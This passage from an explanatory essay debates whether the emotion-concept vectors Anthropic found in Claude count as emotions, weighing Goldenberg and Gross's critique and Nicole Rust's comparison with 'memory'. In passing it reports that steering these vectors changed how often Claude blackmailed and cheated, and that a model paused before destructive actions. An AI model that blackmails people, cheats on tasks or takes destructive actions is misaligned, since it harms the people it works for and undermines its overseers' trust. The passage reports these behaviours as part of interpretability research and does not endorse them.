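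Goldenberg and Gross have a stronger case about speed within a single token, since fear can't make a standard model skip layers. Over a whole task, however, a model can deliberate for longer or act sooner. In Peiris's account of Claude Mythos Preview, discussed earlier, vectors for unpleasant emotions made the model stop and think before taking destructive actions. This changed how the model reached a decision, although unpleasant emotions don't always slow people down.

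Motivation is harder to judge. Steering changed how often Claude blackmailed, cheated and preferred certain tasks, which looks like a change in what it is inclined to do. Goldenberg and Gross ask for more than a shift in next-token probabilities. But a language model does everything by choosing tokens, just as a person does nearly everything by moving muscles, so a useful test has to look at the pattern of changes across many choices.

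*From cacophony to hierarchy* argues that Anthropic's results show such a pattern, because the vectors affect coding, ethical reasoning, preferences and social behaviour. This breadth alone doesn't answer the critique, since a vector for "writing in French" would also affect all those activities without being an emotion. The evidence would be more convincing if strengthening the "afraid" vector produced several of the specific changes that fear causes in people, and if those changes lasted until the threat had gone.

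#### Concepts, emotions and feelings

Some of the disagreement is about words. Goldenberg and Gross conclude that Anthropic may have found "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts". Sofroniew and colleagues describe the vectors themselves in nearly the same words. They also warn that "functional emotions" may work quite differently from human ones. The term doesn't imply that Claude has feelings, so evidence that it has none wouldn't refute their claims.

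In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* (2026), the neuroscientist Nicole Rust defends the functional use of "emotion" by comparing it with "memory". People say that a laptop has memory because it stores and retrieves information, without supposing that it reminisces. Rust thinks a different word might have avoided confusion, but says good alternatives are hard to find.

The comparison works for memory because people broadly agree on what a laptop's memory has to do, but they don't agree on what an emotion has to do. Claude qualifies as having an emotion if it only has to represent a situation as desperate and become more likely to take desperate measures. Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude meets a stricter definition, under which an emotion must also reorganise attention and motivation for as long as the situation lasts. Goldenberg and Gross are right that "functional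 emotion" suggests the fuller set of functions, even though Anthropic defines the term more narrowly.
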